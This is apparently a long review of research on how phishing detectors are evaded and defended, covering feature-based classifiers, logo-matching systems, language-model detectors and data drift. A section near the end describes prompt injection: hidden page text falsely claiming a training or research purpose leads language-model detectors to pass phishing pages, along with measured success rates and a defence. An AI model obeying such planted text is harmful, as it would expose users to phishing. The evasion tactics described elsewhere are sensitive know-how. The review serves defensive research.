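Simonetto and colleagues repeated the attack with different distance limits and search times. Longer searches did little damage to the best networks trained with both attacks and synthetic data, but a larger distance limit did much more. When the limit was raised tenfold, to 5, the TabNet with adversarial training alone detected none of the attacked addresses, while the best TabNet that also had synthetic data detected more than 40%.

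If the features run from 0 to 1, a distance of 5 is enough to move 25 of the 63 features from one end of the range to the other. No phisher could make all those changes freely, since the features include page rank and DNS records. But a phisher who chooses a new address can completely change many of its other features, which a limit of 0.5 does not allow. The original results therefore describe an attacker with unrealistically full knowledge of the model and an unrealistically small ability to change the address.

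### Models that learn from examples in their input

Unlike all the classifiers described so far, newer models for tabular data, such as TabPFN and TabICL, can learn a new task without any change to their weights. Their developers train them in advance on many tables. A user then supplies labelled examples, called the context, along with the new row to classify, and the model predicts its label. Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked such models on three benchmarks, including this phishing task. Small changes to the new rows significantly reduced accuracy even though the context stayed the same.

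Djilani also used the models to attack other classifiers. Altered examples that fooled a foundation model often fooled random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent neural networks for tabular data. An attacker who has some labelled pages may therefore be able to prepare pages that evade detection without training a model or querying the target.

The same design allows a new kind of adversarial training. Djilani gradually replaced examples in the context with attacked versions, without adjusting the weights, and this improved robustness on several of the benchmarks. Developers of phishing classifiers could use this method to respond much faster to a new evasion tactic, because they would only have to swap examples. But it still trains only against attacks that the developer has thought to simulate, and it doesn't make an address harder to edit.

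### Voting models with different priorities

In *Building Robust Phishing Detection System* (2020), Lee, Ye and colleagues built a random forest with 51 features, 13 from the URL and 38 from the HTML. The phisher controls all of them, so any improvement in robustness has to come from training.

Their attack replaces the values of the forest's 20 most important features on a phishing page with those from a randomly chosen legitimate page. The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The forest scored 0.991 without an attack, 0.891 when the attacker altered half the phishing pages, and 0.694 when the attacker altered all of them. Overwriting 20 features chosen at random lowered the score much less, so knowing which features are important helps the attacker.

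To make that knowledge less useful, Lee and colleagues added random noise to some features in the training data, flipping yes-or-no values with a certain probability and shifting numerical values by a random amount. A noisy feature predicts less well, so the forest relies more on others. Adversarial training has a similar effect in the formula from Ilyas and colleagues, where it treats vulnerable features as noisier than they are. The method Lee and colleagues used is cruder because they chose features by importance and at random, without considering how far an attacker could change each one.

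They trained 11 forests in this way, each with noise in 10 to 19 features, and tried two ways of combining them. One picks a forest at random for each page, and the other takes a majority vote. In the tests below, the attacker altered half the phishing pages.

| Features that the attacker overwrites | Ordinary forest | One of 11 forests, picked at random | Vote of 11 forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
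| 20 at random | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.966 |
| The top 20 of a single forest | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.947 |
| The 20 that rank highly most often across 11 forests | Not tested | 0.932 | 0.950 |

The vote performed almost as well as a single forest without an attack, and clearly better when the attacker targeted important features. Its advantage was larger in the worst case, when the attacker happened to choose the best forest to imitate. In that case, a single forest detected about 50% of phishing pages at 80% precision, while the vote detected 84%.

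These figures come from a test set with only 3.4 legitimate pages for each phishing page. Under every attack in the table, the vote could detect about 90% of phishing pages at a precision of about 90%, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 3%. Lee and colleagues report that practitioners consider one phishing page per thousand legitimate ones realistic. At that ratio, only about 3% of the pages the vote flagged would be phishing. The detection rate also includes the half of the phishing pages that the attacker did not alter, so the rate for altered pages could be as low as 80%.

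In one test, much of the protection depended on the attacker not knowing which features the model relied on. Lee and colleagues trained a single forest with noise in the ten most important features. It resisted an attack on the ordinary forest's top 20 features well, because the noise had changed which features it relied on, and fewer than half of those 20 were still among its own top 20. But an attack on the noisy forest's own top features lowered its score from 0.987 to 0.791, which is worse than the ordinary forest's 0.891 under the corresponding attack.

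The vote probably does more than hide how the system works. Its forests rely on different features, so an edit that fools one may not fool the majority, and a fully informed attacker might have to change more of the page. But Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for the easiest way to defeat the vote. They leave attacks that respond to the system's output to future work and note earlier findings that combining classifiers does not guarantee robustness. The method also failed to help a support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a boundary instead of a set of trees.

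### Scrambling the features

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, hide the features more thoroughly. Their method, Protective Operation Chains, picks up to three of the original features at random, applies a random function, such as a sine or logarithm, to each, and combines the results by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It does this 20 times and trains the classifier only on the 20 new values. An attacker who knows that the detector measures the length of an address still doesn't know how a shorter address will affect the score.

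The researchers explain the benefit with two yes-or-no features that both have the value 1. If a classifier uses their sum, changing one feature reduces the sum from 2 to 1, and the attacker has to change both to reduce it to 0. This helps only if the classifier still treats a sum of 1 as suspicious. If its learned threshold is 1.5, changing one feature is enough to evade it.

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian tested 13 kinds of classifier on four datasets. In the simplest attacks, the phisher shortens the address, adds internal links, or does both. In the more complex ones, the phisher knows and changes a given share of the detector's original features. The table gives the average share of detections lost, first for ordinary classifiers and then for those with operation chains.

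| Dataset | Shorter address and added links | 30% of features changed | 70% of features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNU-Phish | 31.0% → 26.4% | 15.7% → 10.4% | 35.6% → 33.5% |
| DeltaPhish | 90.2% → 67.8% | 23.8% → 17.2% | 42.1% → 29.5% |
| Mendeley | 65.0% → 27.2% | 27.5% → 22.6% | 53.1% → 45.2% |
| UCI | 97.0% → 43.5% | 43.1% → 42.5% | 35.0% → 22.6% |

The chains helped most against the simple attacks, especially on the Mendeley and UCI datasets. Against attackers who changed more features, the average gain was often only a few percentage points, and some detectors became much weaker. When attackers changed 70% of the features on LNU-Phish, the share of detections that the random forest lost was 41 percentage points higher with chains than without. When attackers added internal links on DeltaPhish, detectors lost an average of 43% of their detections with chains and 21% without. Apruzzese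 and Subrahmanian advise against using chains with the best classifier on DeltaPhish, and do not claim that chains make any detector immune.

Their statistical test found no significant difference in detection rate between the two groups of classifiers when there were no attacks. But the test pooled strong and weak classifiers and did not examine the false positive rate separately. For the best ordinary classifier on the Mendeley data, an ensemble of randomised trees, the chains raised the false positive rate from 0.6% to 2.9%.

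The method gave more consistent protection when the chains left out some of the original features. When they used 19 of the 27 features on LNU-Phish, the simple attacks had no effect on the best classifier, and its detection rate stayed above 83% in all ten attacks. But the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 7.3%. Much of this protection must come from removing features.

### When the attacker can test a page

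Noise and operation chains both make it harder to work out which edit to try, but an attacker who can see verdicts can test edits instead. The search for the minimal evasion cost, for example, edits the original page and checks only whether the classifier still flags it. It runs the same way whether the classifier uses the original features, 20 scrambled ones or the votes of 11 forests. If a low-cost evasion exists, the search will find it, and the attacker doesn't need to know why it works.

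A detector that picks a forest at random for each page is somewhat harder to probe, because the same page can receive different verdicts. But the attacker can submit each edited version several times and keep the edits that make the detector flag the page less often. Liang and colleagues defeated Chrome's phishing filter even though its features were scrambled.

Hidden features are more useful against phishers who make one or two standard edits and never test the result, as most phishers may do. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian also point out that a developer can draw new chains each time the detector is retrained, so what an attacker has learned soon goes out of date. A careful attacker would then have to search again, but this may not take long if the detector reveals its scores, since the search by Montaruli and colleagues needed only about 30 queries per page.

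## Are appearance and meaning harder to fake than page statistics?

A phisher can redirect every link on a page without visitors noticing, but can't change the page's appearance as freely, because visitors have to believe they are on the bank's website. A copy of Harrow Bank's login page has to look like the original, but it has to sit on another domain because the phisher doesn't control the bank's. Hardly any legitimate page looks like one company's website while sitting on another's domain. A classifier that could measure this combination reliably would have a conserved feature that, unlike the password field, is also useful. Hacking an old website, such as a bakery's, and hosting the copy there wouldn't help the phisher either, because the domain still wouldn't be the bank's.

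### Matching a page to a brand

Reference-based detectors look for this combination. Each has a list of frequently imitated brands, with their logos or screenshots and their real domains.

VisualPhishNet compares whole screenshots. Its neural network converts each screenshot into a list of numbers, and is trained to make these lists more similar for pages of the same brand than for pages of different brands. The detector finds the reference screenshot with the closest list and reports a match if the distance is below a cut-off.

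Phishpedia compares the logo on a page with its list of brand logos. One network finds the logo in the screenshot. A second network converts it into numbers and computes its similarity to each logo on the list, on a scale where identical logos score 1. If the best score reaches a cut-off, such as 0.83, Phishpedia assigns the page to that brand and checks whether the page's domain is one of the brand's own. If it isn't, Phishpedia flags the page. PhishIntention follows the same steps, but it also uses the text in the logo and flags a page only if the page asks for login details.

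Suppose the logo on the fake Harrow Bank page gets a similarity of 0.95. Phishpedia identifies the brand, finds that the domain isn't Harrow Bank's, and flags the page. If a change to the logo lowers the similarity to 0.80, Phishpedia doesn't identify a brand, so it never compares the domains, which is the check that is hardest to cheat.

### Results on real phishing pages

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of these detectors in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They collected pages from addresses reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, between July 2021 and July 2023. After removing error pages and keeping at most 1,000 copies of each design, they had 451,514 phishing pages imitating 270 brands. They gave the detectors the same brand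 references, which covered 110 of those brands. To measure false positives, they used 2,500 archived snapshots of 100 popular websites.

The table includes Involution, a general image network that the researchers used to compare logos.

| Detector | Compares | Detection rate, listed brands | Detection rate, all brands | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
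| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishIntention | Logos, if the page asks for login details | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0.0% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |

PhishZoo, an older detector, flagged 86% of the phishing pages but also 94% of the legitimate snapshots. It named the right brand for only a third of the flagged phishing pages that imitated a listed brand.

Phishpedia's false positive rate is so high that if 1% of pages were phishing, only about one in twenty of its alarms would be correct, even for listed brands. Of the 100 legitimate websites, 86 had no connection to any brand in the training data. When Phishpedia mistakes such a site's logo for a listed brand's, it flags the site as phishing because the domain doesn't belong to that brand.

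PhishIntention's false-alarm rate of zero is less certain than it would be with 2,500 independent snapshots, because the snapshots come from only 100 websites, 25 from each. If snapshots of the same site tend to get the same verdict, the test is closer to one with 100 pages, and a true rate of up to about 3% could have produced no false alarms. In another experiment, PhishIntention wrongly flagged three of 110 genuine brand pages, partly because its reference list included Santander's "santander" domain but not "santanderbank".

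The reference list also affects detection. When Ji and colleagues added 103 newer images to a list of 3,064 logos, Phishpedia's detection rate for listed brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%.

The researchers then examined 1,000 phishing pages that Phishpedia had missed. The logo was out of date on 19% of them, had an altered background on 16%, and was absent on 9%. On another 25%, Phishpedia had found a logo that looked right to the researchers but had not matched it to the brand. Of the 206 of these pages they analysed further, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.83, just under the cut-off. Some phishers may have adjusted their logos to score below it, but an outdated logo could equally come from an old template.

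Phishing pages also don't always have the logos and login forms that the detectors rely on. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), Ji and Kim, two of the same researchers, sorted 19,131 phishing pages from 2024 by what they contained. About 11% had no logo, half had no login form, and 8% had neither. An attack that collects typed passwords can put the password field on a later page than the first one the victim opens.

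This explains many of PhishIntention's misses. Ji and colleagues examined 1,000 phishing pages that it missed, and on 377 of them the network had found a convincing logo. The extra checks that PhishIntention uses to prevent false alarms, mainly the one for a login form, had dismissed all but 28 of those 377 pages as legitimate.

### Altered logos

*From ML to LLM* (Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) introduces PhishOracle, a tool that turns a legitimate page into a phishing page. It applies up to 12 kinds of change to the HTML, such as adding a pop-up login form, and five to the appearance, such as fading, rotating or watermarking the logo. It also generates a lookalike domain.

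The researchers tested four detectors, three of which they had retrained on recent data. The Stack model combines three kinds of boosted trees and uses features of the URL and HTML. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google that accepts text and images, had no special training. It identified the brand, then assessed whether the domain belonged to that brand.

| Detector | Input | Detection rate, ordinary phishing pages | Detection rate, PhishOracle pages |
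|---|---|---|---|
| Stack model | URL and HTML | 98.3% | 70.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 88.4% | 72.9% |
| Phishpedia | Screenshot | 81.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Screenshot | 97.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HTML | 73.8% | 67.6% |

The two columns show different sets of pages, not the same pages before and after an attack. The ordinary phishing pages came from PhishTank, while PhishOracle made its pages from legitimate ones. This difference matters most for the Stack model. Many of PhishOracle's HTML changes, such as disabling links, are typical signs of phishing, so the tool made legitimate pages more suspicious instead of disguising phishing pages. The Stack model may have missed the generated pages simply because they still resembled the legitimate originals.

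The samples for the visual detectors were also small, with 170 altered pages for Phishpedia and 107 for VisualPhishNet. Phishpedia's precision fell from 97% to 76% because the test with altered logos had far fewer phishing pages and Phishpedia detected a smaller share of them. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 21 of the 82 legitimate pages in both tests, a false positive rate of 26%, so the altered logos did not cause extra false alarms.

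Ji and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They took genuine pages from the 110 listed brands, paired them with lookalike domains, and changed only the logo. Some changes were visible, while others were perturbations, slight pixel changes calculated to mislead a neural network. The table shows the share of pages that each detector flagged.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
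|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Rotated | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Calculated perturbation, average of five methods | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Capital letters changed to small ones or the reverse | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Different font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Different colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

Even with the original logo, Phishpedia missed a third of the pages. One reason is that it compares only the main part of the domain name, so it accepts a lookalike that differs from the real domain only in its ending, such as ".com". A stricter comparison would fix this programming weakness.

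Changing the colours did far more damage than any of the calculated perturbations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers calculated the perturbations on other networks and then tried them on these detectors. An attacker with a copy of Phishpedia could probably calculate more damaging perturbations, but a phisher can change the colours with an image editor, without having a copy.

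### The property and its measurement

These results show that a network measuring a property can be easy to fool even when the property itself is hard to fake. They don't show that phishers can do without resemblance, because a customer still recognizes a Harrow Bank logo in the wrong shade of blue.

The formal definition of a robust feature applies to the number that the classifier computes. Phishpedia's feature is therefore "this network gives the logo a similarity of at least 0.83, and the domain is not on the list", rather than "this page looks like Harrow Bank". Based on figures from Ji and colleagues, the feature's usefulness is roughly 0.51 with unaltered logos, 0.02 with recoloured ones, and −0.05 with no logo, if half of all pages are phishing and Phishpedia's false positive rate is 16.2%. By the definition from Ilyas and colleagues, the feature is non-robust if the attacker is allowed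 to remove the logo, even though it is meant to capture something that phishing depends on.

Phishers can influence the measurement of resemblance because it is computed from an image that they supply. Domain age comes from the WHOIS record, which nothing on the page can alter. To be hard to fake in practice, a feature needs both a property that the phisher can't change and a measurement that the phisher can't influence. Domain age meets the second condition, and it also meets the first if the phisher has little time and no old domain to use. Phishpedia's domain comparison meets both, but it doesn't run if the logo isn't recognised.

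A better network could narrow the gap. Gemini kept a much higher detection rate on PhishOracle's altered screenshots than Phishpedia did. But recognising the brand isn't enough. Gemini correctly identified one altered page as an imitation of Yahoo, then accepted signup-yahoo.com as one of Yahoo's domains. Checking the domain against a list of Yahoo's real ones would have caught the error.

### Do the altered pages still deceive people?

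An altered page that evades the detector still has to convince the victim. To test whether altered pages convince people, Kulkarni and colleagues showed each of 52 students and IT professionals, aged 19 to 26, screenshots of 10 legitimate pages and 15 to 20 pages with PhishOracle's visual changes, all with the address bar hidden. The participants labelled each page as legitimate or phishing. On average, they judged about 48% of the altered pages to be legitimate.

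This suggests that visitors would tolerate many of the changes, but it's weak evidence that they wouldn't notice them. Guessing between two answers would give 50%. Without the address bar, nobody could tell a perfect copy from the original, so the acceptance rate for altered pages needs to be compared with the same people's rate for unaltered ones. The participants also knew that they were looking for phishing, which probably made them more suspicious than somebody trying to pay a bill.

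The study also didn't establish that the pages that deceived people were the ones that evaded detectors. A heavily blurred logo might evade Phishpedia but put off most visitors, while a faint watermark might deceive visitors without evading Phishpedia. The most damaging changes in the experiment by Ji and colleagues haven't been tested on users. Ji and colleagues checked 500 of their altered images by eye and name the lack of a user study as a limitation. The finding that some real phishing pages have no logo doesn't show how many people fall for such pages.

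### A language model that reads the HTML

The meaning of a page's text might be harder to fake than its logo, because the page has to persuade the victim to type in a password. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2024) trained MobileBERT, a language model small enough to run in a browser, on the HTML of phishing and legitimate pages. A program first reduces each page to the parts most relevant to phishing, such as headings, links, forms and scripts. The model then reads these parts as text instead of using a fixed list of measured properties.

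The researchers attacked PhishLang with 15 of the 16 HTML edits from Montaruli and colleagues, allowing 35 queries per page and using the model's score to choose among the edits. PhishLang missed 899 of 6,725 phishing pages, or 13%. Much the same attack had reduced the earlier HTML classifiers' detection rates to zero.

The difference is encouraging, but those edits target specific HTML features that PhishLang doesn't use. An attacker who studied PhishLang would be more likely to change the page's wording, which the experiment left mostly unchanged.

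Saha Roy and Nilizadeh then made six changes to the system. Several altered the program that prepares the HTML. For example, it now discards elements the browser won't display, so adding hidden links has no effect. They used adversarial training for edits the program couldn't undo. The number of missed pages fell from 899 to 91, or 1.4%.

The researchers tested these defences on the same kinds of edit they had designed them for, so the 1.4% is weak evidence of how they would perform against new kinds. PhishLang still missed 29 of 198 pages whose scripts respond to the visitor's behaviour, for instance by waiting for a mouse movement. It detected 97.2% of such pages only after the researchers collected 411 new examples and retrained it.

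Discarding hidden elements is a more durable defence than retraining the model on pages that contain them, because it brings the model's input closer to what the victim sees. However, it works only against hiding methods that the program can detect.

PhishLang's false positive rate depends heavily on where it runs. On the test data, where the legitimate pages came from popular websites, its reported precision and detection rate imply a false positive rate of about 4%. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also ran it for three and a half months on websites with newly issued security certificates, where it scanned 42.7 million domains and flagged 25,796 websites. They checked 2,500 of the flagged sites by hand and found that 112 were not phishing. At that rate, PhishLang raised about one false alarm per 37,000 domains scanned. Its detection rate over the same period is unknown because nobody knows how many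 phishing pages it missed.

### General-purpose models

Large language models that accept images can recognise brands without a reference list. Ji and Kim compared several such models with Phishpedia and PhishIntention on their 19,131 phishing pages, using the official sites of 243 brands as the legitimate pages. They gave the language models each page's URL, HTML and screenshot, and allowed them to answer "uncertain".

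| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Phishing pages "uncertain" | Legitimate pages flagged | Legitimate pages "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 93.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Phishpedia, extended list | 43.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| PhishIntention, extended list | 31.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The language models detected more than twice as many phishing pages as Phishpedia. Phishpedia did much worse here than in the earlier study, where it detected 70.5% of pages from all brands. One likely reason is that Ji and Kim kept at most three pages of each design, so widely copied designs counted for less. Phishpedia's false positive rate was lower, probably because every legitimate site belonged to a brand on the list and passed the domain comparison.

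Allowing the answer "uncertain" makes GPT 4.1 look better than it would be in use, because a browser has to either show a page or block it. A browser that blocked uncertain pages would wrongly block a quarter of legitimate pages. The 2.9% rate is also imprecise because it represents seven websites, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Google's 2009 classifier needed a rate of 0.1%.

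### Text written for the model

A language model takes instructions in the same form as the material it analyses. A phisher can therefore add text to a page to change the model's answer, an attack known as prompt injection. The text might claim that the page is part of a university's security training. It can be placed in parts of the code that the browser never displays, so it doesn't make the page less convincing to the victim.

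*KnowPhish* (2024) describes an early test of this kind, on a detector that uses a language model to summarise a page and identify its brand. The researchers altered 200 phishing pages, in one version by adding text that told the model to answer that the brand was not identifiable. They report that the detector showed "certain robustness", partly because they switched to a model that could read screenshots when the HTML contained no usable text.

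In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested the attack much more thoroughly, on four models from 2025. They put 25 messages in eight places on imitation login pages for ten famous brands, which made 2,000 pages. Without the messages, all four models flagged every page. With a simple prompt that only asked whether the page was phishing, the attack succeeded on 40% of pages against GPT-5 and on 85% against Llama 4 Maverick. Messages that falsely claimed a harmless purpose, such as training or research, worked best.

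The researchers then added messages to 25 real phishing pages, making 225 altered versions, and measured false positives on 250 ordinary, little-visited websites. Their defence marks the page's content as untrusted, tells the model to ignore any instructions in it, supplies the suspected brand's real domains, and checks the format of the answer.

| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, defence | False positive rate, simple prompt | False positive rate, defence |
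|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to return a valid verdict of phishing, including when it refuses to answer. A system that blocked pages when the model refused to answer would stop some of these attacks. The figures may also overstate the current risk because newer models have overtaken the ones tested.

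On the other hand, the attacker used fixed messages and never adapted them to the defence. The defence's instructions also warn the model about some of the claims tested, such as that a page is a demonstration or serves education or research. Even so, GPT-5 with the defence did much worse on the real pages than on the 2,000 artificial ones, where only five attacks succeeded.

The defence worked partly by making Gemma more likely to flag any website, but this wasn't the case for GPT-5, whose false positive rate stayed about the same. GPT-5's rate of 1.2% represents three of the 250 websites, too few to tell whether the true rate is anywhere near 0.1%. The full check averaged 14.65 seconds per website, which is too slow to run before a browser opens each page.

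A recoloured logo works because the victim still recognises it when the network doesn't. Prompt injection exploits the reverse weakness, using a hidden message that the model reads but the victim doesn't see. The conserved property is what the page conveys to a person, and a detector is vulnerable wherever its input or perception differs from that person's.

More capable models can be easier to fool with barely visible text. In a small test with 40 pages, Koide and colleagues added messages in a colour almost identical to the background, gave the models only screenshots, and asked whether the page requested login details. The attack succeeded on eight pages against GPT-5 and on one against the much smaller Gemma. The researchers suggest that models with better vision are more likely to read text that people overlook.

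Using screenshots alone would still remove everything hidden in the code, with little loss of accuracy in identifying brands. In Ji and Kim's tests, Gemini named the right brand for 94% of phishing pages from the screenshot, 72% from the HTML and 30% from the URL. A detector could use the model only to identify the brand and compare the domains with an ordinary program, which messages on the page cannot influence. The defence from Koide and colleagues looks up the brand's real domains, but it identifies the brand from the page's title and descriptive tags, which the phisher writes, and it leaves the final decision to the model.

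## Do robust features stay predictive on later pages and other datasets?

In an evasion attack, the phisher changes phishing pages and legitimate pages stay as they were. But a feature's usefulness depends on both kinds of page. If half of all pages are phishing and +1 is a reading typical of phishing,

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] = ½ (average of *f* on phishing pages − average of *f* on legitimate pages)

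A feature that phishers cannot edit stays the same under attack, but it may not stay predictive. Its relationship to phishing can shift when website owners or browser makers change their habits, or when a researcher collects pages from somewhere else.

### The one-year certificate

The certificate feature in the UCI benchmark shows how this can happen. As written, its coding rule gives −1 to a new certificate from a trusted issuer. It gives +1 only to a certificate more than a year old, which a new phishing site cannot have.

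Soon no legitimate site will have a certificate more than a year old either. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates, decided to cut their maximum lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47. According to Richard Hicks' *47 day certificates*, the limit has been 200 days since 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. The last 398-day certificates expire in April 2027. The one-year rule was already out of date before the change, since a 398-day certificate is over a year old only for its last 33 days.

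Suppose a small shop's website has no visitor rank and a neutral value for its links, but +1 for everything else in the simplified six-feature classifier used for Harrow Bank. Its *L* is −3.2, which gives a score of 0.04. When the shop renews its certificate, the certificate feature changes from +1 to −1. This raises *L* by twice the feature's weight of 1.8, to 0.4, and the score to 0.60, so the classifier flags an honest shop. Once every site has the same value for this feature, its usefulness is zero, even though phishers still cannot edit it. Retraining would stop the false alarms by removing the feature's weight, but only a new coding rule could make the feature informative again.

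Legitimate email changes too. *CyberCane* (2026) describes tests of phishing detectors with cut-offs set to flag 1% of the legitimate emails in public collections. They flagged other kinds of legitimate mail at 9 to 94 times that rate. The detectors could still rank phishing above legitimate mail, but the old cut-offs no longer suited the scores. Scoring each email only by its similarity to known phishing, without using a sample of legitimate mail, reduced the excess false alarms by a factor of 2.7 to 6.1. Rewriting the phishing emails with a language model, by contrast, did not lower the detection rate.

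### Twenty features in two datasets

Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024), in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*, trained a classifier on one collection of web addresses and tested it on another, using the boosted-tree method XGBoost. One collection has 88,647 addresses and the other 19,431. The two collections share 20 features, mostly counts of characters such as dots and slashes.

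| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, 20 shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Larger collection | Larger collection | 92% |
| Smaller collection | Smaller collection | 93% |
| Larger collection | Smaller collection | 51% |
| Smaller collection | Larger collection | 59% |
| Both, merged | Larger collection | 91% |
| Both, merged | Smaller collection | 92% |

Half the test addresses in the smaller collection are phishing, so the classifier's 51% accuracy is no better than guessing. In the larger one, 65% of the test addresses are legitimate, so a program that labeled every address legitimate would have beaten the classifier's 59%.

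Mia and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among its features, to see what had changed. Three features had opposite effects on the score in the two collections: the length of the domain name, the number of question marks in the address, and whether Google lists the page. With all available features in use, the Google listing ranked fourth in importance in the smaller collection but outside the top 30 in the larger one.

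The Google feature probably reversed because a 1 means "listed" in one collection and "not listed" in the other. In the smaller collection, a high value indicated phishing, which would be strange if it meant that Google listed the page. Mia and colleagues matched the columns by their definitions, which would not necessarily reveal reversed coding. When they trained a classifier on the smaller collection and tested it on the larger one, this feature alone moved the scores by an average of 2.57 towards legitimate, about five times the effect of any other feature pushing the opposite way. Some of the collapse may therefore be due to mismatched coding rather than a difference in phishing.

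The experiment also cannot show whether infrastructure features transfer, because domain age, visitor rank and DNS records were not among the 20 shared features.

### A better result, with a problem

Yi, Omotosho and Balogun (2026), in *Phishing URL Detection and Interpretability With Machine Learning*, did include such features. They trained three tree-based classifiers on 11,430 web addresses, with 87 listed features including domain age, page rank and traffic, and tested them on other public collections. On the smaller collection from the previous experiment, accuracy was 95.4% for a random forest, 92.1% for XGBoost and 93.0% for LightGBM, another boosted-tree method. On a collection of 11,481 addresses, accuracy was between 95% and 99%.

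The test collections probably contain much of the training data, which weakens the evidence that infrastructure features transfer and character counts do not. The collection with 19,431 addresses has exactly 4,000 more phishing addresses and 4,001 more legitimate ones than the training collection, which suggests that somebody added new pages to the old set. If so, the published error counts imply an accuracy on the new pages of roughly 93% for the random forest, 88% for XGBoost and 85% for LightGBM.

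The other collection is almost the same size as the original one, and LightGBM scored 99.0% on it, compared with 96.8% on held-out pages from the original collection. A classifier should not do better on unfamiliar data. LightGBM scored 99.5% on the four fifths of the original collection used for training. If the other collection were the original one, LightGBM's expected accuracy would be 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 96.8% = 99.0%, which matches the published figure.

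Even the lower estimates are far better than 51% or 59%. Infrastructure features may explain part of the difference, but collections that share a feature extractor also code their features the same way, which avoids the mismatch that probably hurt results in the other experiment. Yi and colleagues did not train a classifier on infrastructure features alone. LightGBM, the only model that ranked domain age first, detected 88.6% of the addresses in a phishing-only collection, while the other two models detected over 99%, which is weak evidence against infrastructure features.

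Accuracy also understates the increase in errors on legitimate pages. LightGBM's false positive rate rose from about 3% on its own held-out pages to 13% on the 19,431 addresses, while its detection rate went up slightly.

### Learning where the data came from

A classifier can score well by recognising where an example came from. Suppose a developer builds a dataset from legitimate emails sent to a linguistics mailing list around the year 2000 and phishing emails sent between 2015 and 2022. The token "2019" is then a strong sign of phishing, and a word that linguists use often is a strong sign of a legitimate email. Both are artefacts, meaning that they predict the label only because of how the developer collected the data.

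Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, looked for artefacts in six public email collections. They used logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier, both of which gave each word a weight. Models trained to identify which collection an email came from were 97% and 98% accurate. The models trained to detect phishing relied partly on the same kinds of clue, including dates, email headers and markers specific to one collection.

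Models trained on a single collection gave very uneven results on the others. Training on five collections and testing on the sixth worked better. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was between 0.82 and 0.90 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.89 for the support vector classifier. Testing on a collection left out of training is stricter than the test in the web-address experiment with merged training, where the training and test addresses came from the same two collections. A classifier there could reach 91% by distinguishing the two collections and applying a separate rule to each.

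The unwanted class also differs between the collections. Ling and SpamAssassin were built for research on spam in general, while Nazario contains phishing. Some of the failure to transfer therefore comes from testing models on fraud after training them to detect advertising.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also varied the share of phishing. Models trained on a lot of phishing kept a high detection rate at a fixed cut-off, but that rate fell considerably once the researchers limited the number of alerts. If a filter flags 100 emails a day and staff can check only 20, they have to raise the cut-off, and some phishing then gets through. By contrast, models trained on little phishing missed many attacks when phishing became common, though most of their alarms were correct.

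All these results concern emails. The same researchers' *Beyond Generic Phishing Detection* (2026) includes web pages, but it tests whether specialised training helps against finance-themed attacks. The closest parallel for websites comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that hidden page code had opposite effects on detectors that used the same HTML features but were trained on different datasets.

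### Older training data, newer pages

Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained random forests on phishing and legitimate addresses from one year and tested them on later years to measure the effect of aging training data. Their 75 candidate features describe the address, its redirects and network details such as ports, so most are easy to edit. In the table, rows that list the same year twice give cross-validation results, where the training and test addresses come from the same dataset.

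| Training year | Test year | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 21.4% |
| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 33.4% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| 2019 | 2019 | 83.1% | 14.2% |
| 2019 | 2021 | 75.9% | 21.5% |
| 2019 | 2024 | 68.1% | 19.7% |
| 2021 | 2021 | 78.4% | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% |

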